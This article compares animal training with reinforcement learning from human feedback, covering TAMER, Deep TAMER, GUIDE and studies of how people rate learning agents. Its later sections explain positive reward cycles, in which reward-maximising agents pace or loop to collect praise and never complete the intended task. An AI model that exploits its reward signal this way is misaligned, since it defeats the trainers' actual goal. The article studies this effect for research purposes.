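# What animal training shows about how people give reward to learning agents

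## How animals and artificial agents are trained with reward

Animal trainers and machine-learning researchers both use reward to change behaviour. A trainer who feeds a dog when it sits is using what psychologists call operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often the animal repeats it. In reinforcement learning, a researcher arranges for a program to receive a high number when it does something useful. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have tried to combine the two so that ordinary people could teach a robot or program with praise and scolding, much as they would teach a pet. A robot or program that chooses actions and changes its behaviour through learning is called an agent. Its designer has to decide what a person's praise means, and animal training offers long experience of how people give it.

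### Operant conditioning

In his 1951 magazine article *How to Teach Animals*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner told lay readers how to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The dog must be hungry, and the pieces of food must be small enough that thirty or forty of them hardly dull its appetite. The trainer also needs a "cricket", a toy that makes a sharp click. At first the dog learns only that the click means food. The trainer sounds the cricket, tosses a piece of food, waits half a minute and repeats this, never clicking while the dog is begging close by.

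Once the dog turns at the sound and goes straight to the food, the lesson can start. If the dog sits still, the trainer clicks and gives food for any movement. The trainer then clicks only for a turn towards the cupboard, then only for a step nearer, and then only for a movement that brings the nose close to the handle. The trainer may not touch, talk to or coax the dog. Skinner reckoned that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

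In animal training, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and a punisher is one that makes it less frequent. *Positive Reinforcement (R+) Horse Training in Practice* defines both by their effect, so a biscuit that leaves a dog's behaviour unchanged is not a reinforcer. "Reward" is a looser word. *Explosive Detection Dogs*, a review of how handlers select and train dogs to find bombs, defines a reward by what the giver intends, whether or not it reinforces the behaviour.

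"Positive" and "negative" cause more confusion, because here they mean adding something and taking something away. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* says that people take "negative" to mean harmful, when it refers only to subtraction. In the cupboard example, giving the dog food after a touch is positive reinforcement. A trainer who kept the lead taut and let it go slack when the dog stepped forward would be using negative reinforcement. A scolding that made the dog wander off less often would be positive punishment, and putting the food away for half a minute, if it had the same effect, would be negative punishment. When reinforcement stops, the behaviour fades. Skinner calls this extinguishing the response, and tells the reader to let it happen before teaching the dog anything else.

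Food is a primary reinforcer because a hungry dog wants it without training. The click is a conditioned reinforcer, which works only because food has followed it. Skinner wanted it for its speed, since by his account a delay of even one second destroys much of a reinforcer's effect, and tossed food is too slow. Trainers call such a signal a marker because it shows the animal which moment earned the reward that follows. Some call it a bridge, but *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, warns that trainers and laboratory scientists use that term differently.

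At each stage of the lesson, the trainer has a criterion, the standard a response must meet to earn the click. Professionals often state it explicitly. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 28 young Labradors to sit on command. A sit met the full criterion if the dog's hindquarters touched the ground within three seconds of a single spoken command, with no lure. A dog moved on to the next phase of training once it met this criterion in eight trials out of ten.

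Shaping means teaching a behaviour by rewarding successive approximations to it and raising the criterion as the animal improves. At the start of Skinner's lesson, the animal gets food for glancing at the cupboard, but a few minutes later the same glance is no longer rewarded. Computer scientists use the term "reward shaping" differently, to mean adding extra reward to speed up a reinforcement learner.

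### Reinforcement learning

Suppose a program controls a simulated dog on a screen. The program's state, $s$, is its situation at a given moment, here the dog's position in the room. Its actions, $a$, are the moves it can make. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The rule may be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the program receives a reward, $r$, which is a single number. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, make up what researchers call a Markov decision process.

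A learner's usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a learner that treats feedback as reward to maximise is called a reward maximiser. Later rewards normally count for less. A discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step from now and 8.1 two steps from now.

Three quantities follow from this. The value of a state, $V$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

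$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that chance might bring while the agent acts by $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q$, is the same sum with the first action fixed in advance:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

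The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains an action's advantage as the benefit of taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start.

For example, the simulated dog could start across the room from the cupboard, where it can either walk up to the cupboard or leave the room, which ends the session with no reward. Once at the cupboard, the dog always touches the handle, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the session. No other action earns a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Walking up earns 0 immediately and 10 one step later, so its $Q$ is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Leaving has a $Q$ of 0. If the policy chooses the two actions with equal probability, the value of standing across the room is the average of the two $Q$ values, 4.5, and the advantage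 of walking up is $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$.

Once the program has improved enough to walk up nine times in ten, the $Q$ of walking up is still 9, but the value of the state has risen to 8.1, so the advantage has shrunk to 0.9. The action leads to the same reward as before, but advantage measures it against the learner's usual performance, which has improved.

A real program does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them as it goes. In one common design, the actor-critic, an "actor" holds the policy and a "critic" holds the current estimates of $V$. After each step the program computes an error,

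$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state it has just reached. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, describe what happens next: a positive error makes the program more likely to repeat the action in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. For the coin-tossing dog that happens to walk up, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4.5, or 4.5, which is the advantage again.

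Training artificial agents with reward resembles Skinner's training of a dog. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that "model-free" learners, which work without a map of how their actions change the world, closely match theories of operant conditioning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, uses the same definitions as the work on simulated dogs, with the language model as the policy.

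### How people supply the reward

In the simplest case, a programmer writes the reward into the task, as with the score in a game. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, but people can recognise it, so their judgements can replace the formula. For example, a person can watch the agent and respond as it acts, using a button, a slider or a word. Najar and Chetouani distinguish this evaluative feedback, which rates what the agent has just done, from corrective feedback, which also indicates what it should have done.

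Human judgements can also reach an agent through a reward model, a second program that learns from them to predict how people would score a behaviour. *Demystifying AI Agents* (2025) describes the version that developers use for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplies the reward while the main model trains. Some systems combine live feedback with a learned model, as in *GUIDE* (2024), where a model trained on people's live feedback could then replace the people giving it.

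### Why animals count as evidence

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call animal training an "existence proof" that people can teach complex behaviour with simple positive and negative signals. Animals have learned to guide the blind, locate mines in the ocean and detect cancer or explosives. Breland and Breland (1961) reported in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* that their commercial training business had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms had much less success when a person gave the reward, and mostly failed to benefit from the techniques that expert animal trainers use.

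An example of this kind shows that a signal carrying little information can teach some learners a complicated lesson, but it doesn't show how much of the success is due to the trainer's technique and how much to the animal. Trainers also sometimes give the animal more information than a reward does. In Lazarowski and colleagues' study, trainers got the first sits by holding a ball over the dog's head or stepping towards the dog, which conveyed something that a treat or click does not.

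### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward works on a dog only if the dog wants it. Skinner's dog repeats its trick only while it is hungry, and Lazarowski and colleagues balanced their experimental groups by how keenly each dog pursued and held on to a toy, because a ball is a poor reward for a dog that does not care about balls. An artificial agent's reward is a number, which the update rule uses in the same way the thousandth time as the first unless a programmer has arranged otherwise. Someone also has to choose that number. When Ho and colleagues formalise the training of an imaginary dog, they set moderate praise at +0.5 and an electric shock at −1. Nobody knows the equivalent values for a real dog, and they presumably change between meals.

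A trainer can also read a dog's body language. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of 92 dogs in which researchers coded videos of training classes and found significantly more stress behaviours among dogs whose training relied on aversive methods. A trainer who notices such signs can ease off before the lesson fails. An agent on a screen usually shows only its actions, so the person watching has to guess whether an odd move is a habit or a random trial.

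Trainers also unintentionally give information to their animals. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that a detection dog may learn to respond to the trainer's body language instead of the odour. A program that receives only a number from its trainer has no such clues to exploit or learn from.

Animals also bring their own habits to training. The Brelands, who had set out to apply Skinner's methods outside the laboratory, taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When they raised the requirement to two coins, the raccoon spent minutes at a time rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, and the rubbing got worse although it earned no food. Their pigs at first carried wooden coins quickly to a piggy bank. After some weeks or months, the pigs began dropping the coins and rooting at them on the way, and one became so slow that it did not earn enough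 food for the day. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" and concluded that no trainer can treat an animal as a blank slate.

A new neural network is far closer to a blank slate than an animal is. As Rothschild (2026) observes in *The New Associationism*, it starts with virtually no information about its task, and it learns from vastly more data than any human encounters, using algorithms with no known biological implementation. The contrast is weaker for a language model, which has already learned from a great deal of text before anyone scores its answers.

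Most of these differences concern the learner. The way trainers give reward is human behavior, so it should carry over to programs insofar as people treat a program as they would treat a dog. People are more likely to do so when they train a cartoon dog on a screen, as volunteers did in experiments by Ho and colleagues and by MacGlashan and colleagues, than when they compare two paragraphs from a chatbot.

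Researchers who build agents for people to teach have interpreted human feedback in three ways. Some treat it as a score that depends only on the situation and the action, not on how well the learner currently performs. Ho and colleagues argue that people use feedback as a message about the right behaviour, which the learner should interpret rather than accumulate. MacGlashan and colleagues take it as a judgement of improvement, so the same action can earn praise if the learner has been doing badly and disapproval if it has been doing well.

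## The view that feedback is a fixed evaluation of each action

If feedback is a fixed evaluation, the person has a scoring function, $H(s,a)$, in mind, and each button press gives its value, perhaps with some noise. If walking up to the cupboard earns the simulated dog a 5 on its first attempt, it also earns a 5 on its hundredth, however much the dog has improved.

A designer who assumes that feedback is a fixed evaluation of each action can store and reuse every rating, pool ratings from different days, and fit a model that scores actions nobody has rated. The person can then stop giving feedback. If ratings also depended on the learner's performance, old ones would go out of date whenever the learner improved. The assumption also suits many tasks. In Tetris, covering a hole with a piece is usually a poor move, and a person watching can see that without knowing whether a beginner or an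 expert is playing.

The assumption does not specify how the learner should use the scores. The learner can choose the actions that lead to the highest total score over time, as a reward maximiser does, or take whichever action would score highest now.

### Adding up the feedback

The quickest way to build a teachable agent is to take an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm and let people supply the reward. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) names Cobot as one of the first systems to do so. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot as a program that logged in to LambdaMOO, a text-only online community, and spent most of its time in a busy virtual living room. From May 2000, it acted on its own initiative every few minutes, choosing from nine actions that included raising a topic, introducing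 two users to each other, starting a word game known as a roll call, and staying silent.

Users trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Hugs and spanks also counted, but with less weight. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. It kept separate estimates for each user and combined the estimates for the users in the room.

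In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, which left Cobot very little to learn from. For two users who gave feedback more often, Cobot learned to favor the actions they liked. User M gave feedback 594 times and liked roll calls, which Cobot's policy for M chose 99 per cent of the time. User S gave feedback only 69 times and preferred remarks on the social scene, which Cobot's policy for S chose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random pick.

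Yet the average reward per action fell over the five months, which in reinforcement learning normally means that training has failed. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to people tiring of things they had once enjoyed and to satisfied people no longer bothering to respond. Users M and S both gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their preferences. A reward maximiser counts silence from a satisfied user as a reward of zero, so its estimate of an action's value can fall once people take that action for granted.

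Cobot's task was forgiving in one respect, because a roll call now does little to change what Cobot can do ten minutes later. Baking a cake takes many steps in the right order. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to do it. Sophie was a Q-learner. After each action, a Q-learner moves its estimate of that action's value part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

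$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The step size, $\alpha$, sets how far the estimate moves. Sophie had a step size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. Apart from a penalty for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven, the reward came from the person, who could drag a bar up for praise or down for criticism at any moment. The person could also click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which the researchers used only to learn what people meant.

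All but one participant succeeded, though many of their messages did not evaluate anything Sophie had done. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf. A reward at that point makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up. The algorithm treated each hint as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done.

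About 70 per cent of the feedback was positive, and most participants praised more than they criticised even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. The rate of feedback rose as training went on, whereas it fell with Cobot. By the third quarter, many participants were responding about once per action. In interviews, participants told Thomaz and colleagues that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

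These changes in rate are consistent with fixed evaluation, because a person could judge every action by the same standard and vary only how often they give feedback. They are still a problem for an agent that maximises reward, because its total reward depends on how often people respond as well as on how they judge its actions.

### Which learners people teach best

A designer can make a maximiser more or less far-sighted by changing its discount factor. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, tested which settings suit human teachers. They recruited 791 people online to train cartoon dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile. It started on the tile next to the door, so praising it for going to the door would teach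 it nothing about the other three tiles. The teacher first had to get it to move away from the door, by scolding steps to the right or praising steps to the left, and then teach it to go back.

Every participant had a "brain scanner" that displayed the dog's current estimates and the move it planned to make on each tile. Some participants also had a preview that showed how each rating would change the estimates as they moved the rating slider. Each person trained three dogs for 40 steps each.

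Four of the six kinds of dog were Q-learners with a step size of 0.9 and different discount factors. The other two ignored future rewards and kept either the sum or the average of all the ratings each action had received on each tile.

| How the dog learned | Dogs taught successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
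| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Sum of all ratings | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Average of all ratings | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with the Q-learner that ignored future reward, and their success fell by half as the dog became more far-sighted. The preview did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Chuang and colleagues also proved that a perfect teacher who knows exactly how the dog learns could teach every version equally fast, in 11 steps on average. Participants who succeeded needed about 21 steps or more. The proof suggests that the differences in the table come from what people find natural. Some of the difference may still come from the dogs, because the proof allows rewards of any size, while the participants' slider only went from −1 to 1.

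The poor result for averaging counts against the view that feedback is a fixed evaluation. If each rating were a noisy reading of one unchanging score, averaging would be a sensible way to recover that score. Suppose a teacher has scolded the dog four times for stepping right, at −1 each time, and now praises the same step with a 1. The average is still −0.6. A dog with a discount factor of 0 and a step size of 0.9 raises its estimate for the step from about −1 to 0.8, so it is ready for the second half of the lesson, in which stepping right is praised.

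Chuang and colleagues also took each participant's ratings for a given move on a given tile, shuffled their order, and gave them to 1,000 simulated dogs. No dog learned the task from any participant's shuffled ratings. People had changed their ratings of the same move as the lesson went on, and learning the task depended on those changes. But this task required a reversal, so the result is only weak evidence of how people rate moves in a lesson without one.

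### TAMER

Eleven years earlier, Knox and Stone had described TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). They chose a discount factor of zero because they reasoned that a person watching an agent has already thought about the consequences of its actions. Someone who praises the dog for walking up to the cupboard does so because the handle is there. A learner that adds the praise for touching the handle to the praise for walking up therefore counts the handle twice.

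TAMER therefore treats feedback as a label on what the agent has just done, and learns to predict it. The prediction is written $\hat{H}(s,a)$, to distinguish it from the person's own function $H(s,a)$. At each time step the program does the following:

1. It checks what feedback, $h$, the person has given since the last step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it subtracts the feedback it had predicted for its previous action and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. For a model that keeps a separate entry for each situation and action, this means $\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[h - \hat{H}(s,a)]$.
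3. If $h$ is zero, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
4. It observes the new situation, predicts the feedback for every action it could take, and takes the one with the highest prediction.

The version that Knox and Stone tested described each situation and action by a list of features, such as the shape of the wall in Tetris, rather than giving each its own entry. It predicted the trainer's rating as a weighted sum of those features. Correcting the weights after one rating also changes the predictions for similar situations, so the trainer does not have to rate everything. Another version, used when actions come several times a second, divides each rating among the most recent actions.

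The program does not deliberately experiment. If the action with the highest prediction is a bad one, a good trainer gives it negative feedback until its prediction drops below that of some other action, which the program then tries. The predictions only have to put the actions in the same order as the trainer's numbers, not match those numbers.

Ignoring future reward protects TAMER from some of the failures of a maximiser. If each step towards the cupboard earns 2 and each step back earns −1, a maximiser can accumulate reward by pacing back and forth, which is called a positive reward cycle. TAMER compares 2 with −1 at each step and keeps walking towards the cupboard. Trainers' habit of praising more than they scold also does less harm to TAMER. A maximiser that receives praise at most steps has a reason to delay any action that would end the session, but TAMER considers only the next rating.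 TAMER also skips steps without feedback, so a satisfied trainer can stop responding without lowering the predicted score of a good action.

The drawback is that the trainer has to foresee the consequences of each action. If an early move in a game looks harmless but loses the game twenty moves later, TAMER cannot learn this on its own, and a trainer who misses the mistake will teach it to the agent. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed or hidden results for future work. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that short-sighted agents of this kind tend to overfit, although researchers have used them successfully in several applications.

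Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained it to play Tetris and 19 who trained it on Mountain Car, in which a car stuck between two hills must rock back and forth to build up momentum. The trainers had one key for approval and one for disapproval, and at least a quarter of them could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. RRL-KBR, a program that also estimated a function but learned without a human trainer, cleared 5 lines at the same stage and 50 at its best, after 120 games. Programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

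In Mountain Car, the TAMER agents beat a well-tuned self-taught program for about the first five attempts, and then the program caught up. In both tasks, people's feedback brought the agent to a decent standard very early but not to the highest one, which fits the idea that the agent can learn only what the trainer knows.

Knox and Stone thought it likely, though they had not tested it, that people would raise their standards as the agent improved. They called the trainer's function "a moving target" and asked for a learning method that could follow it. TAMER cannot represent the reason for such a change. It predicts feedback from the situation and the action, without considering the learner's past performance, so when a trainer becomes stricter, the model fits the change as if the action itself had become worse.

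### Deep TAMER and its successors

A weighted sum of features is too simple for a program whose only input is the pixels on a screen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a neural network and taught the program to play the Atari game Bowling. A network normally needs far more examples than one person can supply, so they first trained part of it, without any feedback, to compress two successive screens of 25,600 pixels each into 100 numbers. They then needed the person's ratings only to train the small remaining part.

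Deep TAMER also stored every rating and used it repeatedly. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, or roughly 1,000 signals in a session, and the program used the stored ratings to correct its model every 10 steps. This reuse is the part of Deep TAMER that depends most on feedback being a fixed evaluation, because a rating from the first minute is still used to correct the model in the fifteenth.

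Nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three played equally well. The original TAMER, with five trainers and the same screens, learned nothing useful in that time, and neither did two leading self-taught programs. The result is good evidence that people can recognise better play than they can produce. It is weaker evidence that their ratings stayed constant, because Warnell and colleagues measured how well the agents bowled and did not check whether a given shot earned the same rating early and late in training.

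TAMER has since become a standard tool for studying how people teach. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum use TAMER to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. They tested whether a trainer's face could supply the feedback, because earlier studies had found that people press the keys a lot at first and very little later. In simulation, an agent could learn from ratings that a model predicted from the trainers' expressions alone. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used recorded voice feedback with a TAMER learner that again did not take future reward into account.

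*GUIDE*, a recent system, went back to adding up feedback. The trainer moves a mouse over a window to give a continuous rating at every step, and the program adds that rating to the game's own reward and maximises the total. The design depends on the stated assumption that human feedback follows a function of state and action, $H(s,a) = f$. Fifty people with no special training took part. After ten minutes of their feedback, agents succeeded up to 30 per cent more often than agents trained by the same algorithm without it.

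That is the best modern evidence for treating feedback as reward, but the people were not the only source of reward. In the two maze games, the agent also earned 10 points for reaching its target and lost a point for every step, so it lost points if it wandered about collecting approval. The result therefore supports adding feedback to a coded reward more than it supports using feedback alone.

By 2026, opinion had moved away from treating feedback as a fixed evaluation. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward with predicted human approval. It describes the main theoretical contribution of research on human feedback as recognizing that this feedback is not an ordinary reward.

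### The problem of forgetting

The main objection to TAMER is that praise can make it abandon the behaviour a trainer has just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay put whenever it could see a pink ball, and to move forward if it could see only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which the program summed into one large score, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed put, but it drove forward after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying.

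Suppose that, with both objects in view, the model's score is 10 for "stay" and 6 for "forward". The trainer now gives "stay" a reward of 1. If the program averages the old score with the new one, which is TAMER's update with a step size of one half, the result is

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2} = 5.5$$

"Forward" is still at 6, so the robot goes forward. A smaller step size only delays this. With a step size of 0.1, the first small reward lowers "stay" to 9.1, and the sixth lowers it below 6.

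The trainer presumably meant that the robot was still doing the right thing. But if feedback is a fixed evaluation of each action, the program handled the reward correctly. Staying scored 10 before and 1 now, so its true score is probably between the two. This praise was a punisher as animal trainers use the term, because they define a punisher by its effect on behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed the scenario to expose the fault, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary users would cause it. In the rest of their robot comparison, where one of the researchers did the training, TAMER also tended to lose what it had learned earlier. Their own algorithm, COACH, did not have this problem.

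A defender of fixed evaluation can answer that the trainer used the scale badly. If staying deserves a 10, it deserves a 10 every time, and a better interface could send the full score with one press, however fast the person taps. A satisfied trainer should stop giving feedback, since TAMER ignores silence. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, and most of the agents then kept playing with an unchanged policy. More data would also help, because after nine ratings of 10, a stray 1 lowers a plain average only to 9.1.

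This answer works for the robot example, and for careless rating in general, because random errors tend to cancel as ratings accumulate. It does not work when there is a lasting change in how the person rates. If a trainer gives 100 ratings of 10 and then gives only 1s, the average for "stay" falls below 6 at the 81st low rating. More high ratings at the start would delay this failure, but it would still happen if the trainer kept giving 1s.

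The defence therefore depends on whether people can keep to a constant scale. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the ratings from the 50 people who had trained agents for *GUIDE*. They plotted short clips of play so that similar-looking ones lay close together, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different scores, especially in the two maze games. They attribute this to standards that shift during training, but the plots do not show when people gave each score, so erratic rating could produce the same pattern. The data also do not test the defender's advice, because nobody had asked these people to hold their scale steady.

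Ji and Chen's remedy keeps a fixed standard but drops the fixed scale. They compare two ratings only if the same person gave them within about five seconds of each other, treat a gap of less than 5 per cent of the rating range as a tie, and train a reward model to rank the better-rated clip higher. In the robot example, they would never compare the single 1 for staying with the earlier 10s. A trainer who grew stricter need not create a contradiction either. An early comparison might rank a glance at the cupboard above sitting still, and a later one might rank a touch above a glance, but a single fixed order fits both.

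Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models fitted to the raw scores when the feedback was good. A version that combined many people's judgements still performed well when individual trainers were less reliable. While a person was teaching, the agent learned from the raw scores, as in *GUIDE*. Ji and Chen used the comparisons only to continue the agents' training after the people had left.

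## The view that feedback is a message about the right behaviour

If feedback is a message, the small reward that made MacGlashan and colleagues' robot drive off was a sign that it should stay. Any reward is evidence that an action belongs to the behaviour the trainer has in mind, and any punishment is evidence that it does not. The learner must infer the whole behaviour from this evidence.

Ho and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old who gets candy from his parents for using the toilet. A child who wants to maximise reward learns that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, while one who takes the candy as a message learns that using the toilet was correct. Either child will use the toilet again, so a single action cannot show which kind of learner the parents had in mind. The difference appears in tasks with several steps, where a reward maximiser may find a way to keep collecting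 rewards without ever finishing the task.

### Positive reward cycles

Ho and colleagues built such a task around a cartoon dog in a yard of three by three tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should walk up twice and then right twice, which takes it into the house and ends the session.

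Suppose the owner praises every correct step, at +0.5, and scolds every wrong one, at −0.5. Stepping out of the garden onto the path counts as correct. The dog could walk up, up and right, then turn down into the garden, go down again, and step left to where it started. On the way it gets four praises and two scoldings:

$$0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$$

These signals are all accurate, and a dog that takes them as messages can work out the route to the house. But a dog that maximises reward does better by circling. The direct route gives a total reward of 2 and then the session ends, whereas each lap adds 1 for as long as the dog keeps walking. Discounting does not necessarily make the direct route better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 1.72 and endless laps are worth 2.04. If the owner doubles the reward for entering the house, the direct route rises to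 2.08, but a shorter loop that crosses only one garden tile is worth 2.88.

Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle as a route that brings the learner back to its starting point, includes at least one action outside the target behaviour, and pays more than the target behaviour would. If $f_t$ is the feedback at step $t$ of the route, $\pi^*$ is the target policy and $s_0$ is the starting point, the last condition is

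$$\sum_t \gamma^t f_t > V^{\pi^*}(s_0)$$

They prove that if such a cycle exists, a teacher whose feedback never changes cannot teach the target to a reward maximiser. A reward maximiser ends up with whichever policy yields the most reward, and the cycle means that policy is not the target.

An owner who thinks of feedback as an incentive can easily remove the cycle by rewarding the dog only for entering the house, or by punishing the garden steps harder, at −1 each, so that the punishments cancel the four praises. An owner who thinks of feedback as a message has no reason to do either.

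### Feedback for single moves

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train a school of 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step in the yard. After each move, the person set a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through a scolding, no response and praise to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39 people, the ratings for the six moves that make up a lap added up to more than zero. The average total was +1.20.

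Most of these people thought that dogs take future reward into account. In a fuller analysis published in 2019, Ho and colleagues reported that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is the feedback for the lap in a different order, to nothing.

The message model fits only some of the individual patterns. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by the similarity of their ratings, 17 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the model predicts. Another 17 rewarded any step along the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. In the 2019 analysis, these groups had 15 and 16 people, respectively. The researchers call rewarding the dog for being on the path "state training". This creates an even simpler cycle, because the dog can get praise by pacing back and forth on the path.

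Most of the state trainers had understood the task, since all but five mentioned the house when describing the goal in their own words. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been starting with an easier lesson, staying on the path, or assuming that the dog could already tell path from garden. Under either explanation, the feedback is still a message, but it does not simply mean that the move was correct.

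People might see a shock or a biscuit as an incentive but scolding or praise as a message, so a scale that mixes them could have made the result hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 new people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback. In the physical group, 36 people created a positive cycle, as did 35 in the verbal group, according to a test that also took account of what each person thought a dog would prefer.

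### One dog over many days

A trainer who meets each dog only once cannot withdraw a reward later. Ho and colleagues also had 37 people train a single dog for eight days, and promised them a bonus if it then performed well alone. The dog actually followed a script in which it moved at random for two days, then improved, and walked straight to the house on days six and seven. On the eighth day it walked the lap. The lap still earned a positive total from 24 of the 37 people, and the average was +0.67.

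People gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, but the rewards stayed positive. In a longer version with 41 people, Ho and colleagues had the dog behave perfectly for seven days in a row before the lap. By then the average total for the lap was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

Ho and colleagues count this as support for the message view. Rewards for the steps along the path never disappeared, and anyone who wanted to remove the cycle could have made its total reward clearly negative. But the simple version of the view has trouble explaining why the rewards shrank. If praise meant only that a step was correct, it should have stayed the same, because the step was as correct on day 12 as on day 3.

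The trainers were aware of the dog's progress. In the eight-day version, their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. The message model doesn't account for this knowledge, though Ho and colleagues say that it could. They point to earlier research which found that people who believe a teacher already knows how able they are tend to take praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one.

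### When the learner exploits the cycle

The scripted dog did not respond to feedback. In three final experiments with 180 participants each, Ho and colleagues had people train real learning algorithms. Each person trained one of six algorithms for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four of the algorithms were reward maximisers. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using a map of the yard. The other two algorithms treated feedback as evidence about the target policy.

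A message learner of this kind starts with a list of the policies that the teacher might have in mind. In one version there were 2,592. After each response it updates the probability of every policy by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h$ is the history of situations, actions and feedback so far. The learner assumes that positive feedback is more likely after a correct action. With the settings in these experiments, praise multiplied by about 2.7 the odds that an action was correct, a biscuit multiplied them by about 7.4, and no response left them unchanged. A small reward that follows a large one is therefore further evidence for the action, whereas with TAMER it counted against the action.

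Ho and colleagues first checked that all six algorithms could learn the task. A simulated teacher taught all six by rewarding only entry to the house from the path and punishing steps into the garden or backwards. People taught every algorithm to stay on the path, but only the message learners consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise.

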